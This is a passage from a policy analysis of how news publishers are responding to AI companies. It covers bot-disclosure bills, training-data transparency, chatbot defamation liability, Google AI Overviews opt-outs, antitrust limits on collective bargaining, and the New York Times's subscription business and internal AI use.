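The main objection comes from people who use disguised crawlers for good reasons, including journalists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and 17 other groups asked Hochul to veto the New York bill. EFF cites The Markup, a non-profit news site that investigated whether Amazon ranked its own brands above better-rated competitors. The Markup's crawler presented itself as an ordinary Firefox browser because Amazon might have shown something different to a program that announced it was investigating the company. EFF also objects that New York publishers could get a subpoena to unmask an anonymous crawler without showing that it had done harm.

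The federal bill addresses some of this. The Markup's crawler did not serve a generative AI product, so only the first prohibition could apply, and the FTC or a state would have to show that the crawler was likely to burden Amazon's operations. But "commercial operation" is vague enough for a company to complain to officials that an embarrassing investigation burdens it. In *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, Brown (2026) lists others who may need undisclosed bots, including security researchers, archives, price-comparison companies, and lawyers gathering evidence. An exemption for journalism and research would remove much of the problem, and the newspaper trade body that wrote the bill has reason to want one.

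In November Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, agree that aggressive crawling can slow websites or knock them offline, but think that making every bot identify itself is the wrong remedy. Their objection makes sense for overloaded servers, since a bot that identifies itself uses just as much capacity. But publishers want bots identified so that they can decide whom to refuse or charge.

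### Disclosing what the companies used

Publishers can hardly sue or negotiate over copying they cannot prove. The publishers suing OpenAI learned which of their articles were in its training data only after they had gone to court and sent experts to inspect the data. Sulzberger wants the law to give publishers that information without a lawsuit.

The EU's AI Act already requires some of what Sulzberger calls for. Developers must publish a summary of the material they used to train a general-purpose model. In the Commission's template, they must name large public datasets and the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of text taken. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The duty began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it up to 3 per cent of worldwide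 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

Google's C4 collection drew on about 15 million websites, so a list of ten per cent of the sites in a similar collection would have 1.5 million entries, probably including many local newspapers. But those newspapers could not learn from the list which of their articles the company took. The template also leaves out pages that a chatbot fetches while answering questions, unless the model learns from them. That kind of copying has been growing, while copying for training has been falling.

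In the United States, the TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner obtain a developer's training records to find out whether the developer used its work. The owner would need a good-faith belief that its work was used, and a court could presume it was if the developer refused to answer. A small newspaper could afford to make such a request, but it would have to ask each company separately. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026. The actors' union and the Authors Guild support it, according to Giella.

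The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would instead make the developer file a notice with the Copyright Office before releasing a model. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, welcomed it as a step towards transparency.

AI companies object that their choice of training data is a trade secret. The concern is legitimate, because the mix of sources strongly affects a model's quality and a rival could copy that mix. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument when it sued to block a California law that since January 2026 has required developers to publish a general description of their training data. The objection is much stronger against publishing the exact mix than against telling one newspaper whether its articles were in the training data. The TRAIN Act's private disclosure could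 protect the secret better than a public list, as long as the newspaper had to keep the records confidential.

### Liability for defamatory answers

Sulzberger wants AI companies to be liable for defamation, as newspapers are. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. US law doesn't clearly exempt AI companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post, but many lawyers doubt that it covers chatbots, which write their own sentences. A 2023 Senate bill would have removed the doubt by excluding generative AI from Section 230, but it never passed.

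The harder problem is proving fault, because no editor reads a language model's sentences before they go out. A private person normally has to show that the publisher was at least careless. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, lost the first important American defamation case over a chatbot's answer in May 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that someone had accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist didn't believe the answer and partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Sulzberger complained that AI companies use such warnings to escape liability.

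It is therefore unclear whether one recent American proposal would have helped Sulzberger's cause. New York legislators passed a bill requiring AI services to warn users that answers may be inaccurate, after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several of them. Governor Hochul vetoed it in November 2026 because she thought it might violate free speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The bill would not have made AI companies pay for false answers, and it might have made them harder to sue if judges treat warnings as a defence.

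Europe has no special rule either. The Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but leave harm to reputation to each country's defamation law.

Free speech is the main objection to stricter liability. A company that had to pay for every false sentence about a person might make its chatbot refuse questions about politicians, including those with accurate but unflattering answers. A similar concern underlies *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which protects honest mistakes about public officials. The Times won that case after printing an advertisement that contained errors. Sulzberger could reasonably ask for AI companies to face the same standard as newspapers, but the Times would find it hard to defend a stricter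 one. A sensible middle course would make a company liable if it kept repeating a false claim about a person after that person had reported it, because the company could no longer say it didn't know.

### Refusing AI Overviews without leaving search

Sulzberger doesn't call for a measure that might help publishers more than any of the four he lists: letting them keep their work out of Google's AI answers without weakening their ordinary search listings. Google was his main example of lost readers. It lets a website withhold its text from AI Overviews, but the same setting removes the snippet under the site's ordinary search link, which makes people less likely to click. Another setting, Google-Extended, keeps articles out of the training of Google's Gemini models but does not affect AI Overviews.

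Competition authorities can act against this because Google dominates search. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google a special legal status that lets the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to refuse AI Overviews and still appear normally in search results. By August the CMA had placed requirements on Google, according to *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026) by TollBit, a bot-payment company. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' work for AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse.

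In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, declined to order the publisher opt-out the Justice Department had requested. American newspapers must therefore hope that Google extends any British controls to them, win their own lawsuit, or persuade Congress to act.

Even a perfect opt-out would be much more effective if many publishers used it at once. If only one newspaper withdraws its article about a storm, Google can write the Overview from another newspaper's article. The Overview still draws clicks away from the newspaper that withdrew, which has also lost its link.

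### Why one refusal achieves little

Suppose ten newspapers cover the same hurricane. An AI company would pay up to $100,000 a year to use one paper's coverage and up to $5,000 a year for each additional paper's, because each adds only a few details. Coverage from all ten is therefore worth $145,000 a year to the company. The table assumes that the two sides of each deal split the value at stake evenly.

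| Who threatens to refuse | What the company would lose | Payment to each newspaper | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each newspaper alone | $5,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| All ten together | $145,000 | $7,250 | $72,500 |

The newspapers nearly triple their income by bargaining together, though they produce the same work either way. A newspaper bargaining alone can threaten to withhold only what its work adds to the others'.

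The alliance is also fragile. If nine newspapers refuse and the tenth does not, the tenth has the only coverage for sale and can split $100,000 with the company. It earns $50,000, almost seven times its share of the joint deal. Every member is tempted the same way, so a boycott needs either unusual loyalty or a law that holds it together. A newspaper with a story nobody else has does not need the others, because the company can't get that story elsewhere.

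A joint refusal by publishers would probably work better against retrieval than against training. If Fan and colleagues' results for small models hold for large ones, even a complete boycott would do little harm to a model's training. It would do far more harm to a chatbot's answers about breaking news, such as a hurricane that day, because the chatbot needs current reporting to answer them.

### Where competition law draws the line

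Competition law exists largely to stop sellers from doing what the ten newspapers did. American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors on prices, or a joint refusal to sell, as illegal without asking whether the price is fair. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' pay. The old rates were low and many people sympathised with the lawyers, but that was no defence. Publishers who agreed to withhold their articles until OpenAI paid more would be in much the same legal position.

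Competitors may still lobby together, write technical standards and support each other's lawsuits. They can also offer a joint licence if each member remains free to make its own deals. American songwriters have sold the right to play their songs this way for a century, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the arrangement was not automatically illegal price-fixing. A joint licence saves much negotiation, but it gives publishers less power than a boycott because the buyer can still approach members one at a time.

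Congress has considered an antitrust exception for news. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let publishers bargain jointly with large platforms for a limited period. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but neither chamber passed it. The White House's 2026 framework revives part of the idea by suggesting that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability", as Giella reports. This may be the most promising opening for publishers in federal policy, since it comes from an administration that disagrees with them about fair use. But an AI company that believes it can copy for free has no reason to negotiate with a collective, so the exemption would help publishers much more if the courts also ruled against fair use.

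Danish law allows publishers to bargain jointly, and nearly all Danish news publishers belong to the DPCMO, which they founded in 2021 to negotiate with technology companies on their behalf. It reached agreements with Google and Microsoft over search, and it has threatened to sue OpenAI. Its members have an advantage that English-language publishers lack, because a chatbot without access to the Danish press has few other sources of Danish news.

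Canada's 2023 Online News Act shows how a law requiring payment for news can backfire. It required large platforms to bargain with publishers, who could do so as a group. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. A law can't easily stop a company from avoiding payment this way. AI companies would find it harder than Meta to do without news, since chatbot users ask about current events, but they could drop a small country's press or rely on free sources.

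### The alliances that exist

Publishers had started joining together before Sulzberger's call. In May 2025, thousands of news organisations supported a campaign by WAN-IFRA and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) that set out five principles for AI developers, including that they should use news only with permission, according to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025). The campaign invited AI companies to a dialogue but could not compel them.

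The American trade associations have been more effective at getting bills introduced. The News/Media Alliance and the New York News Publishers Association led the drafting of the New York crawler bill, which legislators introduced on 8 May, more than three weeks before the Marseille speech. The Alliance, which represents over 2,000 media brands, also wrote the federal bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. In September, 300 publishers went to Washington to lobby for it, according to *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026). When the Senate version appeared in November, 131 organisations from publishing, other creative industries and technology signed a letter of support, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*.

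This is the alliance with other creative industries that Sulzberger recommended, and it has formed around his least contentious request. Publishers with licensing deals and those with lawsuits can both support a rule requiring bots to identify themselves, but they would find it harder to agree on a minimum price.

Other groups are working on technical standards. In Britain, the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph formed a coalition called SPUR in February 2026 to develop shared rules for licensing journalism to AI companies. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, set up a group in 2025 to agree on a standard way for websites to indicate whether AI companies may use their pages. A common signal would help publishers more in Europe, where an opt-out has legal consequences, than in the United States.

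Publishers can also put pressure on the AI companies' suppliers. In April 2026 they made a joint demand to Common Crawl, whose copies of the web many developers use for training. It is a sensible target because a single change there could affect dozens of models, but an earlier attempt suggests that progress will be slow. In 2024 Common Crawl promised the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, that it would remove Danish newspapers' articles. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the archive still held many articles from publishers who had asked for removal. Common Crawl's director said its file format was not built for deletion. Common Crawl also cannot recall the copies that AI companies have already downloaded.

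### The "top political donor"

Sulzberger cited political spending as a reason for publishers to join together. He said that a venture capital firm with many AI investments had become the country's "top political donor". He didn't name the firm, but he almost certainly meant Andreessen Horowitz. The firm backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors. Andreessen Horowitz is also a major donor to Fairshake, a similar fund for the cryptocurrency industry.

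The claim is plausible for the 2026 election cycle as it stood in June, but it was false for 2024, when Elon Musk alone gave more than $250 million, far more than Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its accuracy for 2026 depends on whether the firm and its two founders count as one donor, and on large gifts made later in the campaign. Final federal filings for the year are not due until the end of January 2027, and they will not cover groups that keep their donors secret.

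The claim would also have less to do with copyright than Sulzberger implied. Fairshake's money goes to promoting cryptocurrency. Leading the Future mainly wants a single set of national AI rules to replace differing state laws. That could threaten measures such as New York's crawler bill, but it doesn't directly concern fair use. Sulzberger is right, though, that publishers can't match this spending. Their best answer is allies in many congressional districts, which local newspapers have.

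### Music's "Napster moment"

The history Sulzberger told publishers to study is less encouraging than he made it sound. Napster, the song-sharing service, launched in June 1999. Record companies sued that December, won in a federal appeals court in February 2001, and had shut the service down by July. In 2005 they also won a Supreme Court case against Grokster, a successor to Napster.

Their income fell anyway. Sales of recorded music in the United States dropped 54 per cent, from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $6.7 billion in 2015. People moved from Napster to other free services, and many who bought music legally bought single songs from Apple's iTunes store instead of whole albums. Revenue began to grow strongly only in 2016, after subscription services such as Spotify became popular. It reached $17.7 billion in 2024, still more than a third below the 1999 figure after inflation.

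The court victories did not bring the money back by themselves, but after what had happened to Napster, Spotify had to get licences before it could open in the United States in 2011. Publishers may likewise need both a legal right and a product that people prefer to free copies. Such a product can take fifteen years to arrive, and few local newspapers could survive that long.

News also differs from music in ways that weaken publishers' bargaining position. A streaming service needs the Beatles because someone who wants to hear a particular Beatles song won't accept another band's song about the same subject, but someone who wants to know whether a bridge has reopened will accept any accurate report. A court could stop Napster's whole business because its users wanted exact copies of recordings, which copyright plainly covers, whereas a chatbot can stop repeating articles' wording and still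 tell people the news.

Three companies own most of the popular recordings, so it is easy to assemble a music catalogue but hard to do without any of the three, whereas thousands of publishers own the news. Songs also earn money for decades, while most news articles lose nearly all their value within days, so a publisher's articles lose value while it holds out for a better price.

The record companies' fight with AI music generators is a closer guide for news publishers than Napster is. The companies sued two generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Within a year and a half, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both, in return for licensing deals. Getting from Napster to Spotify took much longer. The record companies had fewer owners to organise than news publishers do, and the generators needed recordings that had no free substitute. The news publishers closest to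 that position are those with a large body of work that nobody else has, or those that supply most of the news in a small language.

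## Sulzberger's advice on adapting news organisations

Laws and lawsuits take years, so Sulzberger also advised publishers to act in the meantime by using AI well, getting readers to come to them directly, concentrating on original reporting and explaining why journalism matters. The Times does the first three successfully, but few other newspapers have its money, products and worldwide market.

### How the Times uses AI

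The Times published its principles for generative AI in May 2024. Journalists may use the technology in service of the paper's mission, but they must start from facts they have verified, and editors must review the result. The paper also promised to tell readers when AI had played a substantial part in an article.

In February 2025 the company opened AI tools to the whole newsroom, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). One of them, an in-house program called Echo, summarises articles and briefings. Reporters may not have AI write their articles, but Zach Seward, the paper's editorial director of AI initiatives, told the media-rating site AllSides that they may use it to draft accompanying text, such as headlines and descriptions for search engines.

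The Times gets the most from AI in investigations. *The New York Times builds custom AI tools for investigative reporting* (Allbritton, 2025) describes investigations as the newspaper's main use of the technology. For the Gaza investigation that Sulzberger likes to cite, published in December 2023, software found craters in satellite images, and reporters measured them and confirmed 208 that fitted 2,000-pound bombs. In 2024 the Times obtained more than 400 hours of recorded calls among activists preparing to challenge election results. Software transcribed the calls and picked out passages that looked important, and reporters decided which mattered.

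In both cases the software only had to find things for a person to check. If it mistakes a pond for a crater, a reporter loses a minute. It can also miss real craters, so a count made this way may be too low, but it is unlikely to include many false ones. Seward used a similar model case in *AI news that's fit to print*, a talk he gave soon after joining the Times. In that case, a BuzzFeed News reporter had software search flight patterns for hidden spy planes.

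News publishers also have a legal reason to keep people writing their articles, because American copyright protects only what a human author creates. The law firm Reed Smith warns that if AI produced part of a story, a rival might be able to copy that part freely. A newspaper that let AI write its articles would have less copyrighted work to license to AI companies or to sue them for using.

### Disputes with the staff

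In the summer of 2026 the Times began showing some visitors a new search page with AI-written summaries of its articles. *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reports that this was the news operation's first test of AI text that no journalist or editor had checked. The summaries draw only on Times articles, which rules out some errors. However, The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers* points out that a summary can still misstate an accurate article.

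Managers told the newsroom's union about the test during contract talks in July. The union replied that it broke the paper's own standards, and Jim Luttrell, who chairs the union's unit at the Times, called the AI policy "meaningless" because managers can change it at any time. The union is right about the standards, since unchecked summaries are hard to reconcile with a promise that editors will review the work. Several employees told Tani that the paper needed the tool because its search had long been poor. The Times could have kept closer to its principles by improving the links and excerpts and leaving out the summaries.

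The union wants the contract to require human oversight of any AI the paper uses, which would make the search tool impractical. It also wants unionised staff to share 22.5 per cent of what the Times earns from licensing its work for AI training. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The staff would get $4.5 million to $5.6 million of that if it all counted as training income, but the deal also covers summaries and excerpts. The two sides had not agreed on the AI clauses by late August.

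The Times is also in dispute with its technology workers. In May their union filed two grievances and an unfair labour practice charge, accusing the company of using AI to monitor their performance in breach of their contract (NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026)). Sulzberger didn't mention bargaining with employees in his advice on using AI, but publishers with unions will probably have to bargain.

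Checking what outsiders submit is harder still. On 25 November the Times published a psychotherapist's opinion essay, which readers accused him of writing with AI. The detection program Pangram classed more than 70 per cent of it as probably AI-generated. He denied using AI and said he knew that the paper forbids contributors to use it, according to *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026). Detectors make mistakes, so the score doesn't prove that he broke the rule, but the case shows how hard the rule is to enforce, because several rounds of editing had not settled the question before publication.

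### Using OpenAI's models while suing OpenAI

In 2025 the Times approved tools including Microsoft's programming assistant, GitHub Copilot. Staff could also use OpenAI's models through the company's developer interface if the legal department gave permission (eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*). Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025) contrasted this with the paper's lawsuit, which demands billions of dollars from the same two companies. OpenAI also says, in its public case against the Times, that the paper uses the models it complains about.

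This is a weak charge of hypocrisy. The Times objects to how OpenAI got its training data, and a customer can pay for a product while suing over how the company made it. Magistrate Judge Wang took a similar view in November 2024, when OpenAI sought broad access to records of the Times's use of AI. She compared this to a video game company demanding the gaming history of a copyright owner's employees. She wrote that the owner might have to hand over records of its dealings with that company, but not of its employees' gaming in general.

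OpenAI has a better use for the same fact. If journalists use its models to search documents and write code, that supports its argument that the models do much more than replace newspapers, which could help it on the first fair use factor. It also makes one of the Times's original demands, the destruction of every GPT model trained on its articles, look awkward, because that would take away tools the paper's own staff had permission to use.

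### How the subscription bundle works

Sulzberger's second suggestion was to "be a destination first". The Times does this by selling several products that people use out of habit. Customers can subscribe to its news, games, recipes, Wirecutter product reviews or sports coverage from The Athletic, or pay more for all of them. People who come for the daily puzzle see the headlines and may upgrade, and those who tire of the news may keep paying for the recipes.

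New subscribers usually start at a low promotional price and later move to a higher one. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 about 6.27 million digital subscribers had the bundle or more than one product, 1.56 million had only the news and 3.92 million had only one other product. About 13 per cent therefore paid just for news, and about a third paid just for a different product.

The table shows the results for the third quarter of 2026 from *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026) and *New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers in third quarter* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

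| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All subscribers | 13.76 million | +11.6% |
| Digital-only subscribers | 13.22 million | +12.4% |
| Digital subscription revenue | $421.3 million | +14.6% |
| Monthly revenue per digital subscriber | $9.93 | +1.4% |
| Digital advertising revenue | $109.9 million | +12.0% |
| Print subscription revenue | $126.3 million | −0.7% |
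| Print advertising revenue | $32.7 million | −4.3% |

The New York Times added 420,000 digital subscribers in the quarter and about 1.46 million in twelve months, according to Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers*. To reach its target of 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027, it needs another 1.24 million, or about 250,000 a quarter. Even its weaker recent quarters would meet that pace, including the second quarter of 2026, when it added 280,000. Its shares still fell more than 8 per cent before the market opened after that quarter's results, partly because of a weak revenue forecast (Reuters' *New York Times posts slower digital subscriber growth, shares slump* (2026)).

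Some of the growth may depend on news events. *New York Times subscribers cross 13m on news, lifestyle content demand*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo, linked the first quarter's gains partly to wars and shifting American policy. The third quarter led up to the midterm elections. Digital advertising growth also slowed from 31.6 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third, though the third quarter was measured against a strong figure from a year earlier.

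### What Kopit Levien told investors

When the company announced these results on 4 November, analysts asked Kopit Levien several questions about AI, including whether subscribers would use AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, to negotiate the price. According to Owen, Kopit Levien said the company had not seen an effect so far and was able "to permit, to restrict, or to block specific tools". She also described "human-made journalism" as one of the company's advantages.

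The question was a good one because the Times makes money by moving people from promotional prices to full ones. Some subscribers pay the higher price because they forget to cancel, which an agent won't do. An agent with a subscriber's password could also read the articles and pass on summaries. The Times would still receive the subscription payment, but it would show fewer advertisements, and readers would lose some of the habit that makes them renew. Blocking an agent is difficult when it operates the subscriber's own browser, because its visits look like the subscriber's.

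Although Wirecutter belongs to the Times, it is already losing search traffic. It earns commission when readers buy products it recommends, and many of those readers have found it through Google. Owen reports that Wirecutter is looking for other sources of income as AI reduces those visits, although its referral revenue still rose in the third quarter. The Times can also sell Wirecutter's reviews as part of the bundle.

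Kopit Levien is also spending heavily on video. The Times more than doubled its number of reporter-led videos in the first quarter, and she told analysts that she wanted it to become the "preferred brand for watching news" (TheWrap). A chatbot can summarise a correspondent's report from a bombed street, but viewers who want to see the street still need the video. But much of that viewing happens on other companies' platforms, so video does not necessarily bring people to the Times.

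### Whether other publishers can do the same

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution has followed much the same strategy in one region. When it announced in August 2025 that it would stop printing at the end of the year, it had about 115,000 paying subscribers, 75,000 of them digital-only. If those 75,000 each paid what the average Times digital subscriber pays, they would bring in about $8.9 million a year. The paper had aimed for 500,000 digital subscribers by the end of 2026, which would bring in nearly $60 million a year at the same price.

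But metropolitan Atlanta has a little over six million people, so 500,000 subscribers would be about one in twelve or thirteen residents, including children. The Times can sell to anyone in the world who reads English, and it could afford to buy The Athletic for $550 million in 2022. It is also the only place to get Wordle, while a regional newspaper that licenses a crossword is offering something its readers can get anywhere. The only product unique to a regional newspaper is its local reporting, which is expensive to produce for a small market.

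Publishers that depend on search have to replace most of their audience to become destinations. People Inc got 54 per cent of its traffic from Google search in 2023 and 24 per cent in 2025. Its digital revenue still grew by 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, partly through licensing and Apple News, so it has replaced some of its dependence on Google with dependence on other technology companies. Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos, pero afrontan nuevos retos* reports that People Inc was still growing in November 2026 but expected to slow down as it lost traffic.

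Business Insider had more difficulty adapting. In May 2025 it cut about 21 per cent of its staff, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees that 70 per cent of the business was to some degree sensitive to traffic. A publisher in this position has to pay for adapting while its income is falling, which the Times did not have to do in the AI era.

The Houston Landing, a non-profit local news site, did what Sulzberger recommends. It hired experienced reporters, published original local journalism and let everyone read it free. It started in 2023 with about $20 million from donors, but closed in May 2025 and laid off its 43 employees. Its board said readership had grown but the site had not found enough other income. AI was not the stated cause. The case shows that original reporting and a growing audience don't pay for a newsroom by themselves, since most readers of a free site never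 give it money.

The bundle's general lesson, that people pay for things they use every day, probably applies to other publishers. A local paper might build a habit around high school sport, restaurant inspections or an events calendar. But it could not match the Times's scale or its ability to support expensive foreign reporting with word games.

### Whether the Times's success weakens its claim of harm

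The Times is an unlikely victim because its net income rose by 19 per cent, to $97.4 million, in the third quarter (Katz). OpenAI uses the company's finances to argue that the lawsuit is about money rather than survival.

The Times could have added 420,000 subscribers and still have lost some who stopped at a chatbot's answer, so rising profits do not rule out losses to AI. But the same could be said of any growing business, so the claim needs evidence. OpenAI's expert found no evidence of such losses in visits to the plaintiffs' sites, and the Times has not publicly shown how much better it would have done without AI.

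The usual reply is that the Times is an exception. This is a sound argument about the industry, because small publishers have lost far more of their search traffic and have fewer other ways to make money. Sulzberger's speech was also stronger on other newspapers than on the Times. The reply helps the Times less in court, where the publishers' argument about market harm has to concern the works in the suit. The Daily News group and the two non-profits suing alongside the Times may be better examples of financial damage.

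### Whether exclusive reporting still pays

Sulzberger's third suggestion was to produce journalism "so distinctive it has its own gravity". He said that neither the public nor AI has any other source for original reporting. This is true until the reporting is published. A chatbot can then restate the findings within minutes, and copyright does not protect the facts.

Rivals were copying scoops within minutes long before ChatGPT. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud traced every story French news media published online in 2013. In *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), they report that a quarter of the stories appeared on another site in under four minutes, often with a lot of copied text. Outlets that produced original work still tended to attract more readers, which gave them some reason to keep producing it.

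That is encouraging for Sulzberger, but it may apply much less to AI, because the reward that Cagé and her colleagues found depends on readers knowing whose work it was. A French reader who saw a copied story in 2013 was still on a news site and could easily look for the original. A chatbot's user may never learn which newspaper broke the story, since AI systems seldom name it unless asked.

An exclusive's value after AI has summarised it depends on the story. If the scoop is that a school will close in June, one sentence tells readers nearly everything they wanted to know. An investigation with documents, photographs and forty interviews loses less, because someone who reads only two sentences about it was probably never going to subscribe. A reporter who covers one subject for years also gets the next story before anyone else. Sulzberger's advice therefore suits a paper that sells subscriptions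 to deep coverage better than one that sells advertising next to brief local updates.

So far, AI threatens the income from reporting more than the reporting itself. According to Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, at least five AI agents applied when the trade publication The Media Copilot advertised for a freelance writer. They wrote better than its editor had expected, but sources ignored the ones that tried to report. People talk to reporters because they trust them, want publicity or fear what will appear if they don't, so a bot with no reputation gives them little reason to talk.

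Pachal (2026), in *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*, reports that public relations firms have begun to track which journalists AI systems cite, and that the systems cite reporters with deep knowledge of one subject more than famous outlets. This could also give specialists more access and bargaining power. But the newspaper earns nothing from a citation unless readers follow it, and few do.

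### Whether people value journalism enough to pay

Sulzberger's last suggestion depends on the public supporting journalism once it understands what is at stake. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2024, 85 per cent of US adults said local news outlets were at least somewhat important to the well-being of their community, but only 15 per cent had paid for local news in the past year. About 63 per cent thought their local outlets were doing well financially. Publishers could correct that mistake by explaining their situation better.

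Knowing the facts might not change what people do, however. Pew found in 2025 that 17 per cent of American adults had paid for any news in the previous year. When people met a paywall, 53 per cent usually looked for the information elsewhere, 32 per cent gave up and 1 per cent paid. Only 8 per cent thought individuals had a responsibility to pay for news. Chatbots are an easy alternative, so these habits make Sulzberger's fear about subscriptions more plausible.

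Price is only part of the obstacle to selling subscriptions. *Unsubscribed and Undemanding* (2024), by the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Tori Gorton, describes an experiment that offered 2,529 people in Pennsylvania a free online subscription to a leading newspaper in the state. Forty-four accepted, or 1.7 per cent. An online offer from researchers is easy to ignore, so the low take-up does not mean that the rest would never read a newspaper. Still, the result should worry a publisher that hopes to sell subscriptions by explaining the civic importance of journalism.

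Distrust of AI may give publishers a more effective message. Sulzberger cited a Pew finding that two-thirds of Americans are highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of six countries, 62 per cent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans and 12 per cent with news made entirely by AI. *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Jon Schleuss, president of that union, the NewsGuild, wants publishers to "focus on humans that are telling stories" in response to this distrust. Kopit Levien makes the same appeal when she talks about human-made journalism, but the unchecked search summaries undermine it. People also keep using many products that make them uncomfortable, so those who say they prefer human-made news may not subscribe to it.

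Much of the benefit of reporting goes to people who never read it. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton examined a series by the Raleigh News & Observer on failures in North Carolina's probation system. He estimated that the series cost about $216,500 to produce and led to reforms worth about $62 million in their first full year, mainly because they prevented murders. That is $287 in benefits for every dollar spent. The estimate depends on how one values a life and how much credit the series deserves for the reforms. Even if the true benefit was a tenth of his estimate, the public gained far more than the newspaper spent, and the newspaper could not charge for that benefit.

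A person deciding whether to spend $10 a month has little reason to consider benefits they will get without subscribing. Foundations and legislatures have more reason to consider them, so Sulzberger's case for journalism may persuade them more easily than it persuades customers. Paying habits also vary by country. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 42 per cent of Norwegians paid for online news, compared with 20 per cent of Americans and an average of 18 per cent across twenty richer countries. Norway has a long tradition of newspaper subscriptions and public support for the press, which American publishers cannot create through advertising.
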